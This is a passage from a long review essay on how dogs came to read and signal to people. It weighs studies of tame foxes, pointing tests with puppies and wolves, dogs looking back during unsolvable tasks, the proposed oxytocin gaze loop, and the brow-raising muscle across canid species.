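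A later dispute concerns the foxes' origins. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced Belyaev's foxes to eastern Canada. *Being a Dog*, a review of research on dog domestication, adds that Canadian farmers had already bred these foxes for docility for more than 50 generations, so Belyaev did not start with wild animals. Lord and colleagues mainly dispute the *domestication syndrome*, the idea that selecting for tameness also produces a predictable set of other traits, such as floppy ears and patchy coats. Elinor Karlsson, the paper's senior author, told ScienceAlert that her team couldn't find convincing evidence for it. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a published reply, accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but argues that the team's criteria were so strict that they excluded traits most domestic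 animals share.

The gesture result is better supported than the claim about floppy ears. Both groups of kits came from the same farmed population, so breeding on Canadian farms can't explain why one group did better than the other. But that breeding does limit what we can conclude about dogs, because the experiment shows what further selection for tameness did to foxes that were already fairly docile, whereas dogs began as wolves. The earlier breeding may also partly explain why the unselected kits could follow a pointing gesture at all.

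Ferrets provide some weaker support. *Man's Underground Best Friend*, cited by Kaminski and Nitzschner, reports that domestic ferrets followed pointing much as dogs do, while their wild relatives failed despite being thoroughly socialised with people. But there is little record of how people bred ferrets. Ferrets were used for hunting, so breeders may have selected them for working well with people as well as for calmness.

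### What very young puppies can do

If puppies follow gestures before they have had much chance to learn, that would be evidence against the learning explanation. In a 2008 study by Riedel and colleagues, six-week-old puppies followed a point even when they had to move away from the hand to reach the food. The team found no improvement between six and 24 weeks of age, and concluded that contact with people has no major effect on the skill.

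Udell and colleagues dispute this, citing a reanalysis that two of them published with Kathryn Lord. It found that six-week-old puppies did better in the second half of the test than in the first, and that older puppies did better than six-week-olds. Riedel's team had missed these differences because their tests had too little statistical power. The two findings are compatible, since the youngest puppies could already follow a point to some degree and improved with practice.

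Six weeks may also be long enough for a puppy to learn to follow human hands. By three weeks of age, puppies form simple associations as readily as adult dogs, and adult pet dogs have learned to look at their owner's face for food in as few as three rewarded trials. A few weeks of meals from human hands could therefore be enough. This makes the learning explanation very hard to refute by testing puppies, which is partly a weakness.

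Kaminski and Nitzschner report that dogs don't follow a pointing stick or a mechanical arm. In one of Kaminski's experiments, a person either pointed at the food or stretched out her arm to check her watch, with a finger sticking out in the same direction. The dogs followed the deliberate point and mostly ignored the other movement. The main difference was that the person made eye contact only when she meant to point.

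A dog that had only learned to go where an arm points should have followed both movements. Learning could still explain this, because a dog probably gets food from a person's hands more often when the person is also looking at the dog. But in that case, young puppies should need time to learn the difference. In related tests, puppies ignored gestures that a person had directed at someone else, just as adult dogs did. This suggests that dogs are born with some sensitivity to eye contact, or at least develop it very early.

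### Dogs that grow up without a family

Dogs that have had no contact with people are a poor test of any of these explanations. Puppies raised entirely apart from people may later react to them with "extreme fear and hostility", according to an older study that Udell and colleagues quote, and a terrified dog can't show whether it understands a gesture. Kaminski and Nitzschner add that such isolation might harm a puppy's mental development more generally.

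Dogs that have lived on the street but tolerate people are more useful for testing where the skill comes from. In a 2010 study, Hare's team tested some of these dogs after they had moved to a shelter. The dogs followed pointing as well as dogs that had lived with a family all their lives. But Udell's team found in both 2008 and 2010 that shelter dogs did poorly.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the teams scored the test. In 2008, Udell's team counted a trial as wrong if the animal chose neither container, then compared the share of correct trials with 50%. A dog that guesses in eight trials out of ten and makes no choice in the other two will get four right on average, which looks worse than guessing. When Hare's team reanalysed the 2008 data without the no-choice trials, the wolves' advantage over the dogs disappeared. Udell and colleagues still want researchers to record every trial,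 because an animal can learn quickly from repeated attempts that never appear in the published results. That seems right as a rule for reporting, but 50% is still the wrong benchmark when no-choice trials count as errors.

The former street dogs are the best evidence here that a dog can follow pointing without growing up in a home. They are weaker evidence that it can do so without learning, because a dog that lives on scraps has good reason to watch people's hands, and people regularly feed dogs in shelters. The result fits both the by-product and the wolf-inheritance explanations. It contradicts the learning explanation only if dogs have to learn the skill by living with a family.

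### Breeds and heritability

If people bred dogs for following signals, breeds with a history of working with people should be better at it. *The Role of Life History and Familiarity in Performance* (McCartney and Leavens, 2024) compared 19 trained dogs, such as police and assistance dogs, with 19 untrained pets from working breeds and 16 pets that were toy breeds, mixtures or of unknown breed. In each of eight trials, the owner or the experimenter pointed at one of two toys and held the point until the dog chose. The trained dogs and the pets from working breeds both did better than the other pets and didn't differ significantly from each other. McCartney and Leavens conclude that breeding influences the skill and that training and experience then add to it.

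But many of the low scores may have come from dogs that made no choice. The pets from non-working breeds failed to choose in 38 of their 128 trials (about 30%), compared with one trial in eight for the working-breed pets and 2% for the trained dogs. The test used no food rewards, so the groups may have differed in motivation as well as in how well they understood the pointing gesture. Working breeds also tend to be bigger, and the researchers didn't measure the dogs' size.

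Other breed comparisons point in a similar direction, though not all found a difference. In a study by Udell's team that McCartney and Leavens describe, border collies and Airedale terriers followed a brief distal point without training. Anatolian shepherds, which guard livestock, did so after training. So the breeds differed at least partly in what they did before training, and training could make up for the difference.

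Even clear genetic differences between dogs would not show how dogs came to differ from wolves. *Heritability* is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that is due to genetic differences between its members. Suppose every dog, but no wolf, carries a gene variant that reduces fear of people. This variant could account for the whole gap between dogs and wolves, but it would add nothing to heritability among dogs, because they all have it. Conversely, genes could account for most of the variation among puppies in one kennel, even if the gap between those puppies and a group of wolves came from a difference in upbringing.

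If the skill is highly heritable, breeders could change it today. If early dogs also had heritable differences in the skill, people who preferred attentive dogs could have changed it too. The selection explanation requires those early differences, but they would not be evidence that selection took place.

### Wolves as partners

How wolves are raised strongly affects how they respond to people. Udell and colleagues describe two litters that Frank and colleagues raised in the 1980s. The first litter grew up with a wolf foster mother, and the researchers later had to lure and trap the wolves to get them into their pen. The second litter had much more intensive contact with people and came when called by name.

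Range and Virányi raise wolves and dogs in the same way at the Wolf Science Center in Austria, and continue to work with them as adults. In one test, a familiar person either hid a dead chick in a meadow or only pretended to. Both the wolves and the dogs behaved differently depending on whether she had hidden it, so the wolves were paying attention to what she did.

Wolves also learn a lot from watching other animals. Range and Virányi (2014), in *Wolves Are Better Imitators of Conspecifics than Dogs*, had six-month-old wolves and dogs watch a familiar dog open a box of food six times by pressing a lever with either its paw or its mouth. All 12 wolves in the analysis then opened the box, but only four of the 15 dogs did. Of five wolves that had not seen the lever pressed, just one succeeded. When 13 of the dogs tried again at least nine months later, only four succeeded, so the dogs hadn't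 merely been too young the first time.

It is less certain that the wolves imitated the demonstrator. Nine of the 12 opened the box by the method they had seen, while none of the four successful dogs did. The difference between the species was significant, but nine out of 12 is not reliably better than chance. The study is stronger evidence that the wolves learned what to press than that they copied how to press it. It is also not direct evidence about learning from people, since the demonstrators were dogs. But it makes it hard to argue that dogs had to evolve a general attentiveness that wolves lack.

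Range, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2019), in *Wolves lead and dogs follow, but they both cooperate with humans*, tested cooperation with people more directly. Food was on a tray that moved only when two partners pulled both ends of a rope at the same time. If one pulled alone, the rope came loose. Each animal worked with a trainer it knew well, who didn't speak, look or gesture to it. The 15 wolves succeeded in 61.5% of trials and the 12 dogs in 49%. An animal's species had little effect on its success once the researchers accounted for its earlier experience with the task.

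The two species worked with people differently. When the person reached the tray first and took the end the animal preferred, 14 of the 15 wolves stole the rope at least once, but only two dogs did. Seven wolves and seven dogs then worked with two trays, ten metres apart. After the first tray, wolves set off for the second before the person in 60% of trials, and dogs did so in 35%. When the person went first, dogs followed closely in 70% of trials and wolves in 42%.

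Some of this behavior may not really be leading. The person waited five seconds after the first tray, so a wolf that was just more impatient for food would count as a leader. The person went first only when the animal had not moved off by itself, perhaps because something had distracted it. Impatience and distraction explain the rope-stealing less easily. Wolves can cooperate with people about as well as dogs can, but they seem much less inclined to give way to them.

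### Friendliness and deference

Range and colleagues explain this difference with the *Deferential Behaviour Hypothesis*. They propose that the ancestors of dogs first became less afraid of people. Living close together then led to conflicts over food and other resources, and selection favoured animals that waited, followed and gave way. This produced dogs that people could safely live and work with.

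The behaviour of dogs towards each other fits this idea. Low-ranking dogs often don't try to approach food when a dominant dog is present, while low-ranking wolves are more likely to do so. But natural selection could also have produced this deference without people favouring it, because dogs competing around a rubbish dump might benefit from avoiding fights.

Deference might explain why dogs sometimes follow a point even when they know the food is in the other container. In an experiment by Szetei and colleagues, dogs did this in 79% of cases after a chance to sniff both containers. Kaminski and Nitzschner suggest that dogs treat a gesture as an order about where to go. A dog that obeys orders would do well in an object-choice test, where the order is always correct. However, deference can't be necessary for following a point, since adult wolves can follow points as well as dogs can. A good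 test would be to give both species misleading points. If dogs are more deferential, they should follow these more often than wolves that follow accurate points equally well.

Another proposal is that dogs evolved to be extremely sociable. Range and colleagues cite vonHoldt and others, who in 2017 linked this sociability to structural variants (changes to whole stretches of DNA, such as missing or repeated sections) in certain genes. In people, these genes are associated with Williams-Beuren syndrome. People with the syndrome are very good at following an experimenter's gaze to the right target, according to *Williams Syndrome, Human Self-Domestication, and Language Evolution*. They do worse at the tasks that come next because their attention stays on the experimenter's face. A very strong interest in people could therefore help a dog notice a signal without necessarily helping the dog act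 on it.

Range and colleagues argue that sociability alone can't explain their results, because dogs, being more sociable, should then have succeeded more often than wolves. This is a fair point about the rope test, but those wolves had worked with their partners for years. Sociability may matter more when an animal meets a stranger, or may affect how much contact it needs before it trusts people.

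The evidence that dogs are friendlier than wolves is also mixed. McCartney and Leavens cite a study in which dogs approached people for food or a cuddle, while wolves came only for food. But Udell and colleagues describe another in which four-month-old hand-raised wolves spent more time in contact with people than hand-raised dogs did. Like deference, sociability might affect how dogs deal with people without being the source of their skill with gestures.

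### Which explanations can be true together

Tameness, inheritance from wolves and learning are compatible explanations. Wolves already watched their companions closely. Selection for tameness made it easier for their descendants to accept people as companions, partly by lengthening the sensitive period, and each puppy then learned that human hands were useful to watch. This would explain why well-socialised wolves catch up with dogs, why tame foxes do better than other foxes with an easy gesture, and why former street dogs can follow pointing. This explanation also allows other species to acquire the skill in other ways. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* notes that some dolphins and seals, though not domesticated, seem to understand human signals, usually after years of close contact with people.

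People may also have selected for the skill itself. Kaminski and Nitzschner think they did, mainly because dogs' social abilities are narrow. They argue that a by-product of tameness should have improved dogs' social understanding in general. But when a person asked dogs to fetch one of two toys, the dogs didn't take account of which one she had seen someone put down. Dogs showed people where a hidden object was mainly when the dogs wanted it themselves. Dogs can tell whether someone is paying attention, but so can several other mammals.

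This argument works only against the ambitious version of the by-product explanation. If dogs just lost their fear of people and used skills that wolves already had, there is no reason to expect them to excel at every social task. Learned skills can be narrow too. The retriever puppies' large lead over wolf pups on the marker task is better evidence for direct selection, unless the wolf pups' nervousness around a stranger explains it.

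Tame foxes could help settle this. Researchers would need to raise kits from the tame and unselected lines with people from the first weeks of life, so that both had plenty of contact during their sensitive periods. At four months, they would test the kits on the brief distal point. If the tame kits did as well as dogs and the others failed, selection for tameness would be enough to produce the skill. If the tame kits were calm and attentive but still failed, it would become more likely that dogs were selected directly for the skill, although foxes might also lack something that dogs inherited from wolves. Breeding a line of wolves only for tameness would avoid that problem, but it could take decades.

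## Looking at people for help and affection

Dogs influence people as well as read them. The dog at the cupboard got help by looking up at the woman, but it may not have looked at her in order to get help.

### Cues, signals and requests

A *cue* is anything about an animal that others can learn from, whatever its cause. If a dog keeps scratching its ear, its owner can tell that something is wrong, but the dog scratches because it itches. A *signal* is a behaviour or feature that exists because of how others respond to it. Those responses may have helped the animal's ancestors leave more young, or rewarded the animal often enough that it learned to repeat the behaviour. An *intentional request* is a signal that an animal uses flexibly to get someone to do a particular thing.

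If the woman fetched the broom because the dog looked at her, the look was at least a cue. Calling it a signal requires evidence that dogs look at people because people respond. It would help to know, for example, that dogs look less once looking stops getting results, or that they look (or change their facial expression) more when someone is there to see it. Calling it a request requires evidence that the dog looks most when it wants something a person could supply, that it directs the person's attention to the thing, and that it keeps trying or changes tactics if the person ignores it.

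A dog can make a request in this sense without knowing what the woman is thinking, and such knowledge is much harder to establish. In *Canine perspective taking*, Huber, van der Wolf and colleagues (2025) let dogs discover that they could see a woman chopping carrots when they stood at one plate of food but not when they stood at another. She then forbade them to take food from the plates. Later, with nobody there, a loudspeaker played the sound of chopping, and 28 of 36 dogs went first to the plate from which they had not been able to see her, compared with 20 of 37 that heard street noise. The dogs may have worked out what she could see or avoided the place where they had seen her. Huber and colleagues accept that their data fit both explanations.

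### A container that stops opening

Most research on whether dogs look to people for help uses the *unsolvable task*. An animal first learns to get food out of a container. The experimenter then seals the container and records whether the animal looks at a person, how soon and for how long.

*A Simple Reason for a Big Difference* (Miklósi, Kubinyi and colleagues, 2003) compared pet dogs from puppy classes with young wolves that people had raised at home from the age of four days. In one task the animal had to open a bin, and in the other it had to pull a rope to get a piece of meat out of a cage. After six successful trials, the experimenter fixed the lid or the rope in place and gave the animal two minutes. Its owner or carer stood behind it, so it had to turn round to look at them.

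Five of seven dogs looked back in the bin task, compared with two of seven wolves. Seven of nine dogs looked back in the rope task, compared with two of seven wolves. In groups this small, the difference in counts could be luck. If both species were equally inclined to look, a gap at least this large would appear about 29% of the time with the bin and 13% of the time with the rope. The timing is better evidence, because the dogs looked significantly sooner in both tasks. Both species had got the food equally fast during training, so the wolves were apparently just as able and as keen to get it.

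Miklósi and colleagues concluded that dogs have a genetic predisposition to look at people's faces, and that selection for this kind of communication was one of the first steps in domestication. People treat eye contact as an invitation to communicate, so a dog that looked at them would get a response and have more reason to look again. Even as puppies, dogs made more eye contact with people than wolves did in the large 2021 comparison, according to Scientific American.

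But a difference between species doesn't show what was selected. The wolves had also moved to a farm at three months, where the people who had raised them visited at least twice a week, while the dogs lived with families. Here too, the experimenter pointed only after the wolf had made eye contact with her, which doesn't fit well with the team's suggestion that wolves follow pointing poorly because they avoid looking at people.

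### Asking for help or giving up

Wolves might look back less because they are still busy with the container. *The role of domestication and experience in 'looking back' towards humans* (Marshall-Pescini, Rao and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 15 adult wolves and 14 dogs that people had raised in the same way, 19 pet dogs in Vienna, and 11 free-ranging dogs in India. The animals got food three times by overturning a container, then had three minutes with one screwed to a board. The team also measured *persistence*, the time an animal spent working at the container.

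All 44 dogs looked at a person, as did 11 of the 15 wolves. The wolves were more persistent than any group of dogs. Among the animals that looked, the more persistent ones looked later, less often and for less time, whatever their species. Wolves looked for less time than dogs overall, but this difference disappeared once the researchers took persistence into account.

After the adjustment for persistence, the groups differed only in how likely an animal was to look at a person at all. This is weak evidence that wolves are less inclined to look at people, because three of the four wolves that never looked had spent more than 170 of the 180 seconds on the container, which left hardly any time to look at anyone.

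Adjusting for persistence, however, could remove part of the behaviour the researchers wanted to measure. A dog has to stop pulling at the container to ask for help, so one that asks early would appear less persistent. Time spent on the container also can't be spent looking at a person, so the two measures are bound to be related. The study shows that a difference in persistence could have produced the original result, but not why dogs stop sooner.

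*Why do dogs look back at the human in an impossible task?* (Lazzaroni, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues, 2020) tested whether dogs stop trying in order to ask for help. Twenty pet dogs each faced four upturned containers, one of which they couldn't move, in four conditions: with an unfamiliar woman nearby, with a cardboard figure of Han Solo, with a plain piece of cardboard, and alone. If dogs stop in order to ask for help, they should give up sooner when there is someone to ask, but they didn't. The results were about seven times more likely if company made no difference to persistence than if it did. The dogs also looked at the woman no more often after trying the fixed container than after trying the ones they could open. The researchers concluded that dogs give up and then look at whatever stands out most.

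Hirschi, Mazzini and Riemer (2022), in *Disentangling help-seeking and giving up*, object that the pet dogs looked longer and more often at the woman than at either piece of cardboard, as we would expect if looking has a social purpose. Lazzaroni's team attributes this to pets finding people more interesting, which is also possible. But the woman was a stranger looking at her phone, and the dogs had never seen her handle the food. They had little reason to ask her for anything, so the experiment is poor evidence about what a dog does when its owner is there.

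A fairer test would leave a second reward within reach, as Hirschi and colleagues argue. A dog that had lost interest in the sealed container could then turn to the other reward instead of staring at people. If dogs look at people to ask for help, the dogs that want the sealed reward most should work harder at the container and look at people more, but if looking means giving up, the dogs that work harder should look less.

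Experience affects how much dogs look at people. Labradors that grew up in kennels with little human contact look back later and for less time than pet Labradors. Dogs trained for agility, which have to watch their handlers constantly, look more than untrained pets. Guide dogs and detection dogs look less. Breeding may matter too. In the solvable trials of *Wolf-like or dog-like?* (Maglieri, Prato-Previde and colleagues, 2019), 14 of 17 Czechoslovakian wolfdogs never looked at a person, unlike the German shepherds and Labradors.

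### Showing where the food is

The evidence that dogs are making requests is stronger when the dog knows where the food is and can't reach it at all. In *showing behaviour*, a dog looks back and forth between a person and the hidden food. There is no container to work at, so persistence is much less of a problem.

Commauda, Maglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Showing Behaviour in One Hundred and One Dogs*, tested pet dogs of 43 breeds in their own homes. While the dog watched, an experimenter put food in one of three pots, all out of the dog's reach. She then left, and the owner came in without knowing whether the pots held food. The owner sat down and ignored the dog for a minute, wearing a surgical mask to hide lip movements. In one control trial the owner was there but the pots were empty, and in the other there was food but the dog was alone.

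The dogs switched their gaze between owner and pot more often when there was food than when the pots were empty. They also looked at the full pot longer when the owner was in the room than when they were alone. But they looked at the owner for about the same time whether there was food (3.7 seconds) or not (3.5 seconds).

Neither control would be enough by itself. A dog that looks at a pot more because it contains food, and glances at its owner as usual, will switch between them more often by chance. This can't explain why the dogs looked at the pot more when the owner was present, but a dog left alone might have looked at it less because it was watching the door. Together, the results make it fairly likely that the dogs were trying to direct their owners to the food. Dogs may not be special in this respect, since Marshall-Pescini's 2017 paper cites a study in which wolves and dogs raised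 the same way were equally good at showing a person where food was.

The dogs rarely got their message across. Owners had an estimated 15% chance of working out that there was food if the dog looked at the full pot, and 13% if it didn't. They had instructions not to look at, talk to or touch the dog, so they could hardly have followed its gaze. At home, an owner can look where the dog is looking and get up to check, and the dog can learn which looks work.

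Commauda and colleagues found no differences between breed groups and suggest that everyday life with people matters more than breeding. Some groups had only ten dogs, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference. *Cooperative but Dependent* (Pongrácz and Lugosi, 2024) reports that the work a breed was developed for does influence how much its dogs look at people during a difficult task.

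Owners can also teach dogs new signals without planning to. *Let's talk about "talking" dogs!* (Lenkei, Pérez Fraga et al., 2025) describes online videos in which dogs make noises that sound like "mama" or "I love you" and their owners reward them with praise or a treat. The noises are ordinary growls, moans and whines that people hear as speech. A dog that repeats such a noise because it brings treats is signalling, but the words its owner hears aren't evidence of what it feels. Researchers disagree about whether dogs that press buttons to play recorded words are communicating deliberately. One team that worked with the largest maker of the buttons thinks they may be, while others doubt that dogs can even recognise the distorted recordings as words.

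### Eye contact and oxytocin

Dogs also look at people when no food is available, and people often respond by stroking and talking to them. *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human-dog bonds* (Nagasawa, Mitsui and colleagues, 2015) proposed that this exchange is kept going by oxytocin, a hormone that plays a part in birth, nursing and the bond between mothers and babies. In the proposed loop, a dog's gaze raises its owner's oxytocin, the owner becomes more affectionate, the affection raises the dog's oxytocin, and the dog gazes more.

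In the first experiment, dogs and their owners spent 30 minutes together, and the team measured the oxytocin in their urine before and after. Oxytocin rose in the dogs that gazed at their owners the longest and in those dogs' owners, but not in hand-raised wolves or their owners. The longer a dog gazed, the more its owner's oxytocin tended to rise (a correlation of 0.53). The team found no significant correlation for the wolves.

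In the second experiment, the researchers sprayed either oxytocin or salt water into dogs' noses. Each dog then spent time in a room with its owner and two strangers. Female dogs given oxytocin gazed at their owners for longer, and oxytocin rose in the owners' urine even though the owners had received no spray. Male dogs showed no such effect. This experiment provides better evidence of cause and effect than the first because the researchers controlled which dogs got the hormone, but it supports only part of the loop, and only in females.

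The same laboratory later reported that oxytocin spray increased gazing in Japanese breeds, which are genetically closer to wolves than most dogs are (Nagasawa, Ogawa and colleagues, 2017, *Intranasal Oxytocin Treatment Increases Eye-Gaze Behavior toward the Owner*). Strangers were also in the room during that experiment. In a commentary on it, Tops, Huijbregts and Buisman-Pijlman (2018) ask whether the link between gaze and oxytocin comes from coping with stress rather than from the pleasure of contact.

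Kekecs, Szollosi and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the data from the first experiment in a commentary with the same title as the original study. About 82% of the dog owners were women, compared with 55% of the wolf owners. Oxytocin had risen in women, whether they owned dogs or wolves, but not in men. The difference between women and men narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054), while the difference between dog owners and wolf owners was far from significant (p = 0.66).

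The original team had not tested whether gaze and oxytocin were related differently in dogs and in wolves. Kekecs and colleagues did, and found no significant difference. But with only 11 wolves, the study would have missed the correlation in wolves 71% of the time even if gaze had affected wolf owners as much as dog owners. Detecting a real difference reliably would take about 44 wolves and 44 dogs. The sample is also too small for the reanalysis to show that dogs and wolves are alike, but the reanalysis removes most of the support for a gaze-oxytocin loop that only dogs have.

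Later studies have not settled whether the loop exists even in dogs. Marshall-Pescini, Schaebs and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Oxytocin in the Dog–Owner Relationship*, had 20 women cuddle their dogs for 15 minutes and found no overall rise in oxytocin in the women or the dogs. It rose by more than 10% in eight of the dogs, but also in eight dogs whose owners ignored them and cuddled a toy dog instead. However, the measurements were not very reliable, since the values changed unpredictably when the team's laboratory stored urine samples and measured them again months later. Such noise could have hidden a small real effect, and it could also have partly produced the original finding.

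Comparisons of wolves and dogs also give different results when the animals have had similar lives. Wirobski, Range and colleagues (2021), in *Life experience rather than domestication accounts for dogs' increased oxytocin release*, tested 10 wolves and 11 dogs that people had raised by hand and now lived in packs. Each animal could come to a fence to be petted. Both species spent more time in contact with the person who had raised them than with someone they only knew, though three of the wolves wouldn't approach the less familiar person. Petting had no detectable effect on oxytocin in either species, and levels were highest after the animals had been fed.

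Ten pet dogs, by contrast, had higher oxytocin the longer they had been in contact with their owners. This suggests that living as a pet matters more than being a dog, although the sample was small and the study measured touch, not gaze. It found no effect on the people. Some papers still treat the loop as established, including *Bonded Green Exercise* (2026).

### From bonding to selection

If better studies confirmed the loop, it would help explain how a dog and its owner become attached and stay attached. Each would respond physically to the other in a way that made further contact more likely. The loop would not by itself show that dogs evolved to look at people because looking brought them care.

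The human half of the loop could be much older than dogs. If eye contact with a baby raises a mother's oxytocin, a dog might set off the same response even if its ancestors were never selected for it. The dog's half could be old too. Oxytocin is involved in bonds in many mammals, and the 2019 study cites evidence that wild chimpanzees' levels rose after grooming, particularly with close companions. If wolves already responded to each other in this way, the loop could be a by-product of tameness. Owners could also have taught their dogs to gaze at them by rewarding the gaze with attention.

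To show that gazing is an adaptation for getting care, researchers would need evidence about both inheritance and breeding success. Marshall-Pescini's 2017 paper provides some evidence of inheritance in today's dogs, citing studies that found a genetic basis for looking back at people. But the oxytocin studies measured hormones and behaviour over an hour or two, not whether dogs that gazed more got more food or protection, or whether more of their pups survived.

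It makes more sense to look for such benefits in free-ranging dogs, because their survival can depend on food from people. In India and Morocco, they looked at people about as soon as pets did, although people had rarely if ever helped them get at food. This could be because dogs that watched people had survived better for generations, but learning or inheritance from wolves would explain it equally well, as with the former street dogs that followed pointing. The Moroccan dogs looked at the cardboard Han Solo for as long as they looked at a real person.

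## The evidence on "puppy-dog eyes"

When a dog looks up at a person, the inner ends of its brows may lift, which makes its eyes look larger and its face younger, or perhaps sadder. Researchers call this the *inner brow raise*, and it is coded as AU101 in DogFACS, a system that trained coders use to record dogs' individual facial movements. The muscle that lifts the brow is the *levator anguli oculi medialis* (LAOM), a small strip that runs from the middle of the forehead to the inner half of the upper eyelid.

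In 2019 the brow raise became a famous example of something people had supposedly bred into dogs. PBS's *Canines evolved puppy dog eyes to woo human companions* suggested that pets could owe their expressive eyes "entirely to us". This popular account combines five premises:

1. Dogs have a brow muscle that wolves lack.
2. The muscle is new in dogs.
3. Dogs use it to communicate with people.
4. People respond to the raised brow with care.
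5. Because of that care, dogs with more expressive brows left more offspring.

People could have selected for expressive brows even if the muscle predates domestication and the dogs moved their brows only to look around. But selection required that people took better care of dogs with expressive brows and that those dogs had more offspring as a result. Researchers have studied these two premises much less than the anatomy.

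### The muscle in dogs and wolves

For *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs*, Kaminski, Waller and colleagues (2019) dissected the faces of six dogs and four wild wolves. The dogs were a mongrel and five pedigree animals, ranging from a Chihuahua to a bloodhound. The two species had nearly identical facial muscles except around the eye. The LAOM was a separate muscle in the dogs, but the wolves usually had only a few muscle fibres there among a lot of connective tissue, and sometimes a small tendon that merged with the ring-shaped muscle that closes the eye.

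A second muscle, the *retractor anguli oculi lateralis* (RAOL), pulls the outer corner of the eye towards the ear. Three of the four wolves had one, but it was generally thinner than a dog's.

One dog, a Siberian husky, was missing a muscle, but it isn't clear which one. Kaminski and colleagues name the RAOL in their main text and the LAOM in a note to their table. The difference matters because they examined only ten animals. If the LAOM were equally common in both species, a sample like this would have it in all six dogs and none of the four wolves only about 0.5% of the time. If the husky had no LAOM, the split is five of the six dogs and none of the wolves, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 5% of the time.

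"Lack" is also a bit strong for the wolves. Bridget Waller, one of the study's leaders, told PBS that wolves were not a "completely blank slate", because they had sparse fibres that evolution could enlarge.

The team also filmed 27 dogs in British shelters and nine wolves in two animal parks while a stranger stood in front of each animal for two minutes. The typical (median) dog raised its inner brows ten times and the typical wolf twice. Coders graded the intensity of each movement on a five-step scale. Dogs and wolves didn't differ reliably in how often they made the faintest movements, but only dogs made movements at the top two levels.

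These films are consistent with the anatomy, but they don't isolate its effect. Twenty of the 27 dogs were Staffordshire bull terriers, so the sample represents that breed much better than dogs in general. The dogs and wolves were also filmed in different situations. In *‘Puppy Dog Eyes’ Are Associated With Eye Movements, Not Communication*, Bremhorst, Mills and colleagues (2021) point out that a shelter dog deprived of company has more reason to watch a visitor than a wolf in a park does. The dogs were probably also closer to the visitor and had to look up more.

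The films also can't show how wolves use their brows with other wolves. In *Domestication constrains the ability of dogs to convey emotions via facial expressions*, Hobkirk and Twiss (2024) suggest that the wolf's tendon and few fibres may be enough for small, quick brow raises that other wolves notice and people miss. They had to play their own films at quarter speed to catch the subtler movements. It is a guess that wolves can see these movements in real time, but it is a reasonable objection to treating the wolf's brow as useless.

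### An old muscle

Comparing dogs with wolves can't show whether dogs gained a muscle or wolves lost one. To find out, researchers have to look at the rest of the dog family.

Cunningham, Shankar and colleagues (2024) dissected ten coyotes from Texas for *Coyotes can do ‘puppy dog eyes’ too* and found a distinct LAOM in every one, about as large as a dog's and in the same position. Coyotes sometimes breed with dogs, so the team also analysed DNA from four of the coyotes. None had significant dog ancestry, though between 21% and 68% of their ancestry came from red wolves.

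*Raising an Eye at Facial Muscle Morphology in Canids* (Sexton, Diogo and colleagues, 2024) examined three more coyotes, two dogs and five foxes. *Beyond Domestication* (de Souza‐Junior, Souza and colleagues, 2026) added 12 animals killed on roads in Brazil, from four South American species: the pampas fox, the hoary fox, the crab-eating fox and the maned wolf. It also cites a 2024 study by Smith and colleagues that found both eye muscles well developed in African wild dogs.

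| Animal | Specimens | LAOM |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 9, from three studies | Present in all, or in all but the husky |
| Grey wolf | 4 | A few fibres or a small tendon |
| Coyote | 13, from two studies | Present in 12, hard to make out in one |
| Four South American species | 12 | Present in all |
| Red fox | 2 | Apparently absent |
| Gray fox | 2 | Absent or very weak |
| Arctic fox | 1 | Possibly present |

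The South American species split from the line that led to wolves and dogs about nine or ten million years ago. If their common ancestor had no LAOM, the same muscle must have evolved separately in South American canids, African wild dogs, coyotes and dogs. A much simpler explanation is that the ancestor had the muscle and it later diminished in grey wolves.

Studies disagree about foxes. De Souza‐Junior and colleagues list red and gray foxes among the animals known to have both eye muscles, but Sexton and colleagues found neither muscle clearly present in these species. Even if these foxes lack the LAOM, it isn't necessarily new in dogs. Red and gray foxes branched off before the South American species did, so the muscle could have appeared after that and still be millions of years older than dogs. It may be older still, since Cunningham and colleagues cite descriptions of it in tigers,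 horses and bowhead whales. In that case, the muscle also became reduced in some foxes. The LAOM is also hard to identify in fox dissections, because it is difficult to tell apart from the edge of the muscle that closes the eye.

Sexton and colleagues suggest that these muscles might be linked to social living, since coyotes and dogs are more social than foxes. But grey wolves are among the most social canids, and their LAOM is one of the weakest. Nobody has a good explanation for why it became reduced in wolves.

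### When did wolves lose it?

The LAOM is therefore much older than domestication, but people could still have selected for it. It depends on when the wolves' muscle shrank.

If the muscle shrank before dogs and today's wolves separated, the first dogs inherited only traces of it, and it grew larger again over later generations. Waller was describing this possibility when she spoke of evolution enlarging a few sparse fibres. People's preferences could have driven that growth, but so could the benefits of better eye movement or a wider field of view. If the muscle shrank after the separation, dogs kept what their wolf ancestors had, and what needs explaining is why wolves lost it.

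Either way, one of the two lineages changed within a few tens of thousands of years. Wolves could have changed that fast. Cunningham and colleagues note that wolf numbers collapsed after the coldest part of the last ice age and that today's wolves descend from the survivors. Chance alone can make a rare trait common in a population that small. A change in wolves requires only one step, whereas the rebuilding explanation requires a loss followed by a recovery. The change in wolves is therefore more likely, but not by a huge margin, because enlarging a muscle that still has some fibres is probably easier than evolving one from nothing.

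An intermediate possibility is that the LAOM varied among the ancient wolves that gave rise to dogs, as its size does among coyotes today, and that people preferred the animals with more mobile brows. Selection would then have preserved or strengthened an old trait. Cunningham and colleagues accept that their results can't fully rule out a role for communication with people.

All four dissected wolves came from North America, two from Alaska and two from Michigan. None of these studies examined wolves from Europe or Asia, where dogs arose. Wolves around the Great Lakes have interbred with coyotes, which makes it odder that the Michigan wolves had no proper LAOM.

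### Fast and slow muscle

Domestication may have changed how dogs' facial muscles work as well as their size. *Fast-twitch* fibres contract quickly but soon tire, while *slow-twitch* fibres can stay contracted for longer. Burrows, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary divergence of facial muscle physiology between domestic dogs and wolves*, found that dogs' facial muscles contain mostly fast-twitch fibres, whereas wolves' contain a larger share of slow-twitch fibres.

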